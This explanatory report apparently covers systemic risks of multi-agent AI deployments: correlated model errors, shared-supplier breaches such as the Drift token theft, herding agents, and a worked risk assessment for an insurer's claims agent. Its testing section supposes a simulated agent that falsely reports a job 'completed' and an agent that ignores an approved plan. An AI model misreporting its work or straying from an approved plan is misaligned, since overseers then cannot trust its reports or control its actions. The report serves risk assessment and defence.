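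A record of where each fact came from allows a narrower rollback. Xie and colleagues built a software layer between agents that keeps such a record. It splits each message into claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It lets matching claims through and returns contradictory ones to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite the message. For claims it can neither confirm nor reject, the deployer chooses whether to check all of them, only those from influential agents such as coordinators, or none.

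If an agent keeps sending a contradictory claim, the software drops it after a set number of attempts so that the exchange doesn't continue forever. In tests with deliberately planted errors, the software kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. This protection depends on the confirmed claims being true. If the wrong delivery date enters the record as confirmed, the software will block the correct date as a contradiction.

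In a rollback, the retailer should first stop the affected agents and correct the original source, because agents that restart before the source is corrected will read the wrong date again. It can then use the record to correct everything that relied on the date, and restart a few agents before the rest.

Rollback cannot undo a sent email, a payment or a day a customer spent waiting at home. The retailer needs to prepare remedies for these in advance, such as sending a correction, cancelling a booking or paying compensation. Staff should check the list of affected customers before any remedy goes out, because an agent working from the same faulty records could write to the wrong ones.

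## How many agents fail at once through shared models, tools and markets

Agents that never communicate can still fail at the same time. Suppose 40 retailers' agents run on one model, and an update makes the model read 03/04 as 4 March instead of 3 April. All 40 agents would start ordering for the wrong date. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together because they depend on the same thing. Limiting what agents pass to each other can stop an error from spreading between them, but it doesn't help here because each agent gets the error directly from the shared model.

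### Different models, same wrong answers

Agents that run on different models may still fail together if those models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 models for such overlap. For each pair, they took the multiple-choice questions that both models had answered wrongly and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option.

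| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Rate from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 on the HELM leaderboard | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% comes from the smaller set, although Reid and colleagues quote it as if it covered all of the models. Most questions in the larger set had ten options instead of four, which gave the models more ways to disagree.

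Neither figure measures how often two models are wrong together. Suppose two models each err on 10% of questions and, when both err, give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If they always err on the same questions, they give the same wrong answer on 6%. The study's figure would be 60% in both cases. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some of the agreement arises because certain wrong options are more tempting than others. Multiple-choice tests are also a limited guide to how agents fail at longer tasks.

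Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and architectures. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer tests gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the judges always err together. Judges from Google's Gemini family had a correlation of 0.40 with each other, so changing provider made little difference. Pairing a leading judge with an open-weight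 one (a model anyone can download) reduced the correlation to 0.07.

Shared errors can also affect people who deal with many companies. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have got no interviews. With the models, around 20% got none. Some of them may not have suited any of the jobs, so the difference may not be entirely unfair.

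The effect on hiring is more mixed. In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person and applicants chose among their offers. When every firm used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked better, because the same people received most of the offers. But the firms hired fewer of the best candidates.

### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose a retailer has three agents check each refund and follows the majority. Each agent errs 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in

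3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of cases.

If the three checkers always err together, the majority vote is wrong in 10% of cases, the same as a single checker. If they share one outcome, right or wrong, in 60% of cases and err independently in the rest, the majority is wrong in 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2.8%, or about 7.1% of cases. The vote then removes less than a third of a single checker's errors, compared with nearly three quarters when the checkers always err independently.

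The 60% in this example is an assumption about all refunds, whereas the 60% that Kim and colleagues measured covers only questions that both models got wrong.

More checkers would not help much. With 15 checkers under the same assumption, the majority would still be wrong about 6% of the time, because the shared errors remain. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a general version of this limit. For models that are each right with probability α, the error rate of a very large vote approaches

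Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly the models depend on a common source of difficulty. For models that are right 90% of the time, the limit is about 0.2% when ρ is 0.2 and 4.9% when ρ is 0.6.

The formula assumes that one normally distributed factor explains all of the shared errors, but real models appear to fail together more often than it predicts. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 were wrong on 16 of them (3.3%). A similar one-factor calculation, based on how often pairs of models erred together, had predicted 0.11%. On 200 harder questions, all were wrong on six, against a prediction of one. The gap remained when the pool had only one model per provider. Six is a small sample, and a faulty answer key could account for some of these questions, but pairwise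 figures are still an unreliable way to estimate how often every checker will fail.

A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weaker models probably also lowered the vote's accuracy. The retailer would do better to check refunds against its payment records than to add more models to the vote.

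### One supplier with access to hundreds of companies

Companies can also fail together because they gave the same supplier access to their data. Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens for many of those companies, which let one service access another without a password. Many of these tokens gave access to the companies' customer records at Salesforce.

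According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an attacker got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from it. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens.

The attacker used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August, according to Google's advisory on the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The attacker exported large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

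One of them was the internet security company Cloudflare. Cloudflare (2025) reconstructed from its logs that the attacker copied the text of its customer support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes. The company learned of the attack six days later. In the stolen text it found 104 Cloudflare access tokens, which customers could have pasted in while asking for help. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse.

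The published investigation does not attribute any part of the breach to the AI in Drift. The attacker stole stored tokens and did not need to trick the chatbot, so a calendar tool with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. AI played at most an indirect part, because a chatbot is more useful when it can reach customer records. The incident is therefore good evidence that shared integrations are dangerous, but it reveals very little about how AI agents behave. It still matters to anyone deploying agents because an agent supplier may hold the same kind of tokens for many customers.

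Clari/Salesloft says genuine Drift traffic comes only from a known set of internet addresses, so a customer that accepted Drift's token only from those addresses would probably have blocked the attacker. Cloudflare recommends such restrictions and now replaces its integrations' secrets every week.

A single company may have little reason to worry about how many others share its supplier. Suppose 700 companies each face a 1% chance of a breach in a year. If the risks are independent, about seven companies suffer a breach each year. If the whole risk comes from one shared supplier, there are usually no breaches, but about once in a century all 700 companies suffer one together. Each company's own risk is 1% either way, but with a shared supplier, insurers, regulators and breach specialists would have to deal with all 700 cases in the same week.

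An outage at a shared supplier can also stop many agents at once. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that services from all three companies failed within about 90 minutes of each other on 3 September 2026 and recovered within two to three hours. SpaceX blamed the failure of xAI's Grok on an outage at its Memphis data centre and apologised to other companies that use its computing capacity. Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceX. Some people speculated that users of the failed services then overloaded OpenAI, but ITPro does not establish a common cause.

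If the speculation is right, a backup model can fail because everyone else has the same backup. A deployer should ask where its backup runs and have a way to continue without any model. Outages are common enough to justify the effort. Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that leading AI services had six major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. The count comes from users' complaints, so it does not show how long each disruption lasted.

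### Buyers that react to the same price

Agents with different models and suppliers can still fail together if they respond to the same signal. Reid and colleagues give the example of shopping agents that all switch to whichever insurer or energy company has just cut its price.

Suppose 300 retailers each use an agent to order one pallet of dishwasher parts a week from supplier A, B or C. Each supplier can ship 100 pallets a week. Every agent follows the sensible rule of buying from the cheapest supplier. A supplier that gets more orders than it can fill raises its price by $4 for the next week, and one that gets no orders cuts its price by $2.

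| Week | A's price | B's price | C's price | Supplier that gets all 300 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $98 | $99 | $100 | A |
| 2 | $102 | $97 | $98 | B |
| 3 | $100 | $101 | $96 | C |
| 4 | $98 | $99 | $100 | A |

In week 4 the prices are back where they started, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. No agent has made a mistake, and the three suppliers together have exactly enough capacity, yet each is overwhelmed one week and idle for the next two. If a rush raised the price by $6 instead of $4, every price would also end each cycle $2 higher.

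The agents would do better to spread out, but the tests in which agents had to divide targets showed that language models are bad at this. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) found that in simple games, language models were far better than people at making the same choice but far worse at spreading out.

Running a different model in each agent may not solve the problem either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves, within its mathematical model, that adding more agents does not dilute the risk of a fault in a model they all share. It also proves that some common risk can remain even if every agent has a different model and suffers only independent shocks. This happens when agents respond to each other and the strength of their response depends on conditions around them, as when investors copy each other more in a panic.

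A retailer can reduce its part in the problem by telling its agent to switch only when the saving reaches a set minimum. If every agent had required a saving of at least $5, none would have moved for A's price of $98. A larger price cut would still attract all of them at once.

### The Flash Crash as a comparison

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Reid and colleagues put the temporary loss at roughly $1 trillion and count automated trading among the causes of this "Flash Crash". A joint report by the US securities and futures regulators later that year described a feedback loop. One investor's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a rate set by trading volume, regardless of price. Other traders' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the first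 program sell faster. The futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover.

Like the purchasing agents, the programs made each other's effects worse without exchanging messages. But the comparison is limited. None of the programs was a language model, and they were not copies of each other. One very large order helped start the crash, whereas the dishwasher example needs only many small ones. Traders can also resell a contract in a fraction of a second, but nobody can resell a pallet of parts that fast. The crash is therefore weak evidence of how likely agents are to destabilise an ordinary market. Markets for things that agents can buy and resell instantly, such as advertising space or computing time, are a closer match.

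### A taxonomy of systemic risks

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, classifies the ways interacting AI systems could harm a large part of society. It lists 17 risks in seven categories.

| Category | What goes wrong | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | The way agents interact keeps the system from its goals | Inadequate communication, observation sensitivity, uncontrollable communication |
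| Start-up | Early decisions shape everything that follows | Initial signal propagation |
| Limit | The agents settle into a stable but harmful pattern | Collective quality deterioration, strong coupling, herding, strategic misalignment |
| Exit | Agents that distrust the system leave it | Emergent distrust |
| Coalition-building | Groups of agents form and harm the whole | Echo chambers, power imbalance, tacit collusion |
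| Resource management | Agents overuse or unfairly divide a resource | Mismanagement of shared resources, discriminatory allocation |
| Complexification | Simple risks combine into larger ones | Unpredictable evolution, lack of system-level safety, chaotic behaviour |

The 300 purchasing agents are an example of herding. Strategic misalignment is less obvious, and Darius and colleagues illustrate it with a future welfare system in which each party responds reasonably to what it can see. An agent labels some applicants high-risk, and other departments' agents adopt the label. People in that group apply for less support to avoid scrutiny. The system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need, and the government cuts the budget.

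The taxonomy draws on earlier research and two invented scenarios, the welfare system and an electricity grid. It helps assessors think of questions to ask but contains no estimates of how likely the risks are. It also covers only risks that emerge from interaction, so the Drift theft does not fit easily into it. Assessors who use the taxonomy should add shared models and suppliers.

### What could limit common failures

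A deployer can take some precautions alone, but the stronger versions need somebody with authority over many organisations.

| Control | A deployer | A marketplace | A regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model diversity | Uses different models for its own agents | Makes members disclose their models | Requires disclosure across an industry |
| Delays | Staggers its own agents' orders | Holds all orders for a set time | Sets a minimum delay for every marketplace |
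| Circuit breakers | Pauses its own agents | Pauses trading on its site | Coordinates pauses between marketplaces |
| Limits on supplier concentration | Keeps a second supplier | Supports connections to several suppliers | Supervises large suppliers or caps their share |

On the open web, usually only the deployer's own precautions are available.

**Model diversity** protects better against faults in one model, such as a bad update, than against errors that most models share. Buying from several vendors may not provide real diversity, because developers often train smaller models on a larger model's outputs. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the smaller models can inherit the larger one's weaknesses.

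Diversity can also reduce accuracy. If the retailer combines one checker that errs 10% of the time with two independent ones that each err 25% of the time, the majority is still wrong in 10% of cases, so the retailer has paid for two more checkers without improving accuracy. In the simulated job market, firms collectively did best when each used a recent model, even though the recent models' errors were more alike than those of randomly chosen models. A retailer should therefore look for models that are both accurate and different, and measure both on its own cases.

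**Delays** give people and other agents time to react. Reid and colleagues suggest that marketplaces require a delay between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. But a delay can also make swings worse. For example, if the three parts suppliers learned about orders a week late, A would keep its price at $98 for a second week and receive 600 orders instead of 300. A delay works better if suppliers can see pending orders and agents can withdraw them.

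Staggering the reviews is probably better still. If orders were evenly divided among the suppliers at first and only 30 of the 300 agents reviewed their supplier each week, A would gain about 20 orders in the first week instead of 200. However, most retailers would miss a good price for a while.

**Market-wide circuit breakers** apply to every trader at once. The parts marketplace could, for example, limit switching when more than 60 retailers change supplier in one day. Reid and colleagues recommend several levels, which would slow trading in a mild surge and stop it in a severe one. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging evidence, although prices might have recovered without it.

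Circuit breakers can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced one that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. It closed them twice in four days, and the regulator then suspended it, partly because investors seemed to hurry to sell before the markets closed. For breakers that protect shared resources, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the thresholds secret so agents cannot exploit them. But secrecy makes it harder for honest traders to plan, and stock exchanges generally publish their thresholds. A pause on one marketplace may also send every agent to another, so a regulator may have to coordinate pauses across marketplaces.

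**Limits on supplier concentration** deal with cases like Drift. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to assess how dependent they would become on a technology supplier before signing a contract, and it places the most critical suppliers under direct supervision. It does not cap any supplier's market share. A cap would limit how many companies fail together, but it could force some of them to use a less secure supplier.

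A second supplier also makes a complete outage less likely but can make data theft more likely. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance of an outage and a 1% chance of a data theft in a year. With two suppliers, the chance that both have an outage in the same year is only 0.01%, and even then the outages would probably fall on different days. But if both hold tokens for all of the retailer's records, the chance of at least one theft rises from 1% to almost 2%. The retailer can avoid most of this extra risk by giving the backup supplier no access until it is needed.

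## How to carry out a risk assessment that covers all of this

An agent's mistakes, a breached legal duty and a problem at a supplier that hundreds of companies share can all harm the same customers, so a deployer needs one assessment that covers all three. The assessment can follow eight steps.

1. List the agents and name an owner for each.
2. Map each agent's data, permissions, legal duties and connections.
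3. Write scenarios in which one failure leads to another.
4. Estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do.
5. Choose controls.
6. Test the connected system with the controls in place.
7. Decide whether to deploy, and within what limits.
8. Set the events that will trigger a new assessment.

Suppose a home insurer handles 200,000 claims a year. Its claims agent reads each claim, chooses one of 400 repairers and sends a file to the repairer's agent through a file-transfer tool that many insurers use.

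### Agents, data, duties and connections

Microsoft's *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization* advises companies to keep a single inventory of all their agents, which a small company can at first maintain by hand. The insurer finds three agents that affect claims: the claims agent, an agent that checks repairers' invoices, and a coding assistant that maintains the link to the transfer tool. The coding assistant can read the tool's password, though nobody had thought of it as part of claims handling. The head of home claims becomes the claims agent's owner, with authority to stop it.

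The insurer then maps each of the claims agent's connections.

| Connection | What passes through it | Main legal duty | Who controls the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims database | Whole files, including injuries and bank details | Use the data only to handle claims | The insurer |
| Model provider | Everything the agent reads | Have a contract for processing the data | The provider |
| Transfer tool | Repair files, which it keeps for three months | Have a contract, and report breaches | A software supplier |
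| Repairers' agents | Repair files going out, quotes and questions coming in | Share only what the repair needs | Each repairer |

The map should also include numbers. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, lists several in its *Response to Consultation* (2026) to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, including how many sensitive records an agent can reach, how much money it can move and how fast, how many institutions rely on the same platform, and how long it would take to detect and reverse a mistake. The insurer's most notable number is the roughly 50,000 customers' records that its transfer tool holds at any time, because the tool keeps three months of files, or a quarter of a year's claims.

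### Scenarios that cross categories

For each connection, the assessors can ask what would happen if it passed on too much, passed on something false, stopped working or came under someone else's control. Chemical engineers use similar questions to find hazards in a plant. With four connections, this gives 16 starting points. A claims manager, a privacy lawyer and an engineer then trace the consequences of each one until they affect a customer, a payment or a legal duty.

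One scenario repeats the data exposure from the dishwasher case in a new setting. A repairer's agent asks the claims agent for "background on the damage", and the claims agent sends the whole file, including a note that the customer broke a hip when the ceiling fell.

In another scenario, an attacker gets into the transfer tool and copies every file. The insurer has to report the breach within 72 hours and contact thousands of customers, in the same week as every other insurer that uses the tool.

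In a third scenario, which involves no leak, 6,000 claims arrive in a weekend after a hailstorm and the repairers' agents are slow to reply. The claims agent treats 48 hours of silence as a refusal and marks each claim "no repairer available". Another program closes any claim marked this way. Every agent has followed its rule, but customers with valid claims receive nothing, and the insurer has very likely breached its duty to handle claims fairly.

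### Likelihood and severity

The claims agent sends too much information in about one claim in 10,000. Over a year, the insurer should expect

200,000 × 1/10,000 = 20 exposed records.

The insurer puts the chance that an attacker compromises the transfer tool at 2% a year. The expected exposure from this is

0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 records.

An assessor who looked only for single errors would find the 20 records and miss 98% of the expected total. The mistake also affects spending, because halving the agent's error rate would cut the expected total by only 10 records a year, while halving the time the tool keeps files would cut it by 500.

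In 49 years out of 50, the insurer exposes about 20 records, and in the other year it exposes about 50,020, so the expected value does not describe a typical year. Some records are also more sensitive than others. If 5% of the files mention an injury, the tool holds 2,500 such files, which the insurer should count separately.

The 2% is also a guess. The insurer can find out how much this matters by giving each input a range.

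| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with a leak | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| **Expected records from single errors** | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of a compromise | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |
| Files in the tool | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| **Expected records from a compromise** | 40 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The two results overlap, so single errors could be the larger risk, but only if the leak rate is near the top of its range and the compromise figures are near the bottom of theirs. With the other inputs at their central values, the compromise is the larger risk as long as its yearly chance is above 0.04%, or once in 2,500 years. The insurer can therefore start with the compromise without knowing whether its yearly chance is 1% or 3%.

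Uncertainty can also raise the estimate itself. Suppose the 0.2%, 2% and 10% come from three security specialists whom the insurer trusts equally. The average of their estimates is about 4.1%, which gives roughly 2,000 expected records, twice as many as the middle estimate of 2% gives.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, recommends carrying such ranges through the whole calculation. Software draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the year's loss and repeats this thousands of times. The results form a curve showing the chance of exceeding any given loss, which managers can compare with what they are willing to accept. With the central figures, the insurer has about a 45% chance of exposing more than 20 records in a year and a 2% chance of exposing more than 1,000. If its board accepts only a 1% chance of the larger exposure, the system's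 risk is too high.

### Why multiplying scores can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations score likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The insurer's single errors happen every year but affect one customer each, so they might score 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which makes 10. A compromise of the transfer tool is rare but very serious, so it might score 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which makes 5. Single errors therefore rank higher, although a compromise exposes 50 times as many records on average.

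The scores are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. Here, a severity of 5 is 50,000 times worse than a severity of 2, rather than 2.5 times. Krisper explains that multiplying such scores has no defined meaning because they only stand in for labels such as "high".

Tables that assign a rating to each combination without multiplying can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper retells an example that Anthony Cox, a critic of these tables, based on a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but an ounce is negligible, so the first leak is rated medium and the second high. Over a week, however, the first leak loses 52.5 pounds of fuel and the second only ten.

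Cox also showed that such a table can do worse than random guessing when severe events are rare and mild ones common, which is the usual pattern. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested this in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, using 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The table put the real infections in a sensible order, though its "low" category covered risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. It ranked risks wrongly only when the researchers added artificial cases that fitted the pattern in the data.

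Krisper would abandon the tables, while Vatanpour and colleagues would let them inform decisions but not determine them. The second position seems right for a first sort of 16 scenarios, which mostly means deciding what to discard. The insurer should still calculate the risk of any scenario that could affect thousands of people, however unlikely it looks.

### Choosing controls

The insurer can now compare controls by what each one changes. Suppose a form with fixed fields prevents 90% of the agent's single errors.

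| Control | Expected records from single errors | Expected records from a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,000 |
| Form with fixed fields | 2 | 1,000 |
| Delete files after a week | 20 | 77 |
| Delete files after a day | 20 | 11 |
| Form, and deletion after a day | 2 | 11 |

Deleting files after a week removes 92% of the expected exposure from a compromise but does not satisfy the board, because the tool would still hold about 3,800 files, with the same 2% chance of losing them. Deleting them after a day leaves about 550 files, which is within the limit.

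That result applies to an attacker who copies the files once and leaves. The attacker who stole Drift's tokens used them for at least ten days. An attacker with access to the transfer tool for ten days would collect about 5,500 files even with daily deletion. The insurer could instead encrypt each file so that only the chosen repairer can open it, leaving nothing readable in the tool. Some small repairers would struggle to manage the keys, so the insurer might have to give them a simple program for it or send their files another way.

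The table also omits a benefit of the form. If each file contains only an address, photographs and a description of the damage, the files in the tool are less sensitive, however many there are. But none of these controls removes the copies that the 400 repairers keep, so the insurer also needs deletion terms in their contracts.

The hailstorm scenario needs a different control. The software could send unanswered claims to a person instead of closing them, and alert the owner if more than 50 arrive in an hour.

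### Testing the connected system

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real harm than the last: simulation, a sandbox, a limited pilot and monitored deployment. If two stages give different results, the deployer should find out why before moving on.

In the simulation, the insurer runs its real agents with invented customers and simulated repairers' agents. One simulated agent might behave well, another might ask for every document, a third might never reply, and a fourth might say "completed" when it has only inspected the damage. The insurer has to set up its own agents exactly as it will use them. Reid and colleagues warn that a small change in a prompt can mean testing a different agent. They also suggest checking whether the results hold when the prompts are reworded without changing their meaning.

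Fault injection means breaking something on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. The insurer could make the transfer tool report success without delivering the file, give a repairer's agent false information about a claim, or replace the invoice agent with one that approves everything. It would record how far each fault spread, how long staff took to notice and whether the owner could stop the agents. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues consider such tests more suitable than repeated runs under normal conditions.

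The sandbox uses copies of the real software, still with invented customers. A few large repairers may agree to connect their own test systems, which would replace the insurer's guesses about how those agents behave. In the pilot, three repairers might receive 500 real files a week, with a claims handler approving each one. The handler makes the pilot safer but less informative, because quietly correcting misunderstandings between agents can hide a problem that appears once the handler is gone.

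Simulations are also usually shorter than real use, offer agents fewer tools and contain tidier text than customers write. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. If the agent leaks data in 3 of 30,000 simulated claims and the insurer chooses a factor of 5, the insurer should plan for one leak in 2,000 claims, or 100 a year.

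This method fails when the simulation shows no leaks, because multiplying zero by five gives zero. The insurer can then start from the highest leak rate that would reasonably fit the result, which is about 3/*N* at 95% confidence for *N* independent runs without a failure. A test of 3,000 claims with no leaks is therefore compatible with one leak in 1,000, which would mean 200 a year before any safety factor.

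The insurer can't test whether the 2% is right by simulating the agents, because that depends on how secure the transfer tool's supplier is. But staff could rehearse the response to a compromise by practising cutting off the tool, listing the affected customers and drafting the breach notice, and could time the exercise.

### The decision and when to revisit it

AIUC recommends that the evidence for high-risk uses be reviewed by skilled people who did not build the system and do not run it day to day. This separation matters because a team with a launch date to meet has a reason to accept weak tests. The reviewers can still work for the same company.

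The insurer can approve the claims agent with limits. It might approve the agent for home claims under $5,000, with the current 400 repairers, the fixed form and encrypted files, and refuse all other uses. AIUC calls such a set of limits an operating envelope. The record of the decision should name who made it, the risks that remain, the tests behind it and what would make the insurer reconsider.

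AIUC's list of possible triggers for a new assessment includes a new model, prompt, tool or permission, a new group of customers, a change of supplier and a near miss. If the insurer extends the agent to motor claims, for example, many more files will describe injuries. The insurer can limit the new assessment to the parts that the change affects, provided it can show that the rest still holds.

Slow growth is easier to miss. If five repairers join each month, no single addition looks like a major change, but after two years the agent deals with 520 repairers instead of 400. The insurer should therefore set some triggers as totals, such as 450 repairers or 250,000 claims a year, and review the whole assessment annually even if no trigger has been reached.

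### Four existing methods

Deployers can save time by starting from a published method. The table compares how well four such methods would deal with the insurer's transfer tool.

| Method | What the insurer would do | Estimate of likelihood and severity | Treatment of the transfer tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's Agentic Risk and Capability framework | Select risks from a register and apply the matching controls | Yes, on five-point scales | Could identify the risk, then discard it as too unlikely |
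| Google's self-assessment | Answer seven questions about the agent's safeguards | No | No question about it |
| Microsoft's guidance | Set company-wide rules for identity, data, security and outside connections | No scale, though oversight depends on risk | Partly, through limits on stored data and outside connections |
| AIUC-1 | Gather evidence for an audit and pass repeated tests | No numerical estimate | Partly, through monitoring of third-party access |

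GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework* comes closest to a full assessment. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sorts an agent's risks by whether they come from its components, its design or its capabilities, such as making payments or running code. The website of the government team that developed the framework separates baseline risks that apply to every agent from those that come with a particular capability, so that simple agents are not given controls they do not need.

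The organisation scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and is required to address only those that reach a minimum score on both. In one worked example, 38 risks apply to a research agent. With minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, 10 remain, and the team has to consider 17 controls. For a coding agent, 25 of 48 risks remain, partly because the fictional company in the example sets a lower minimum of 3 for likelihood.

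This avoids multiplying the scores, but the insurer would discard its largest data risk under either set of minimums, because the transfer tool would score 5 for impact and only 1 or 2 for likelihood. Organisations choose their own minimums, so the insurer could fix this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely. Khoo and colleagues tell organisations to look for risks that remain once the controls are in place, including those that arise when capabilities combine.

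Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is much quicker. It asks whether the agent has its own identity, keeps records, allows human oversight, uses a protected model, limits its tools, screens inputs and outputs, and has been tested for prompt injection. The answers produce a list of measures against two risks, rogue actions and data disclosure. An insurer could answer yes to all seven questions and still have 50,000 files sitting in the transfer tool. The assessment is good enough for starting conversations, which is the use Google proposes for it.

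Microsoft's guidance covers the whole company rather than one agent. It calls for attack tests before release and after major updates, a plan for switching an agent off, and communication only with approved outside agents. Its advice to limit how long agents' data is kept covers logs, memory and training data, so the insurer would have to extend it to the transfer tool. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how Microsoft oversees its own agents, with light oversight for those that only retrieve information and more for those that complete tasks or automate workflows. Both documents recommend Microsoft's products throughout, but most of the advice works without them.

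AIUC-1 is the only one of the four that requires outside testers. They must test for harmful answers, false statements and unauthorised tool use at least every three months. Accredited auditors also examine the company's controls. BSI, the British standards body, offers one such audit, the *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. None of AIUC-1's requirements deals specifically with interactions between agents.

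In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. The company seeking a certificate also decides which agent to submit and chooses the auditor. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took payment from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because they insure the same agents. This incentive is real, but it applies only to losses that the insurance covers.

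AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest and says that a supplier's certificate does not show that a particular deployment is safe. If a repairer's software supplier has a certificate, the home insurer should check which version of the agent, which tools and which data flows the auditors examined. AIUC also warns that relying on a few testers could lead to the same errors at many companies.

The insurer could sensibly use Google's questions for a first conversation, draw scenarios from the Singapore register, and do its own calculations for the largest risks. It could then ask outsiders to run the tests it lacks the skills to run itself.

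### Objections to assessment in advance

A general-purpose agent chooses its own steps, and even a few tools allow too many sequences to list in advance. But an assessor does not have to predict the sequence if software limits the effects the agent can have. If the claims agent can send only three fields to 400 known addresses and cannot make payments, the harm it can cause is limited whatever steps it takes.

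The industry has largely settled on this answer for agents that deal with outsiders. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that Singapore's agent framework similarly advises organisations to choose suitable tasks and restrict tools and access from the start. These limits make agents less flexible. For example, a customer whose roof damage has also cut off the electricity may need help that no field on the form describes. Reid and colleagues note in their 2026 report that tight limits also make agents worse at solving problems, and that it is still unclear what highly autonomous agents could usefully do for outside customers.

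Approving plans gives the agent a little more freedom. The agent might propose asking three repairers for quotes and accepting the cheapest one under $2,000. A claims handler approves the plan, and software then blocks any step outside it. Without the software, the agent could ignore the approved plan. If a repairer finds asbestos, the agent needs a new plan, and the customer has to wait for the handler to approve it.

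The insurer can also widen the agent's authority as its record grows. A handler might check every file at first and later only one in 20. But the record builds up slowly. After 10,000 checked files without a leak, the insurer can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, or 60 leaks a year. Most of this evidence no longer applies if the model changes. The record also doesn't measure the risk from the transfer tool, which would look safe until an attack. Widening authority gradually therefore works for frequent, small failures but should not replace a limit on rare, large ones.

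Another objection is that assessments keep useful systems from the people they would help. Microsoft warns that rigid rules stifle innovation and suggests starting with monitoring and adding restrictions later. This is reasonable for an agent that searches public documents, but if an agent sends medical notes to strangers, restrictions added later come too late to prevent the disclosure.

The objection is stronger when it compares the agent with the work it replaces. Suppose human claims handlers send one file in 4,000 to the wrong place, or 50 a year, and the agent would leak 20 records a year. An insurer that delayed the agent for a year because of those leaks would cause 30 extra exposures. If the handlers use the same transfer tool, keeping them would not reduce that risk either. Reid and colleagues recommend human performance as one of the baselines in testing, and an assessment that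 leaves it out can easily favour the more harmful option.

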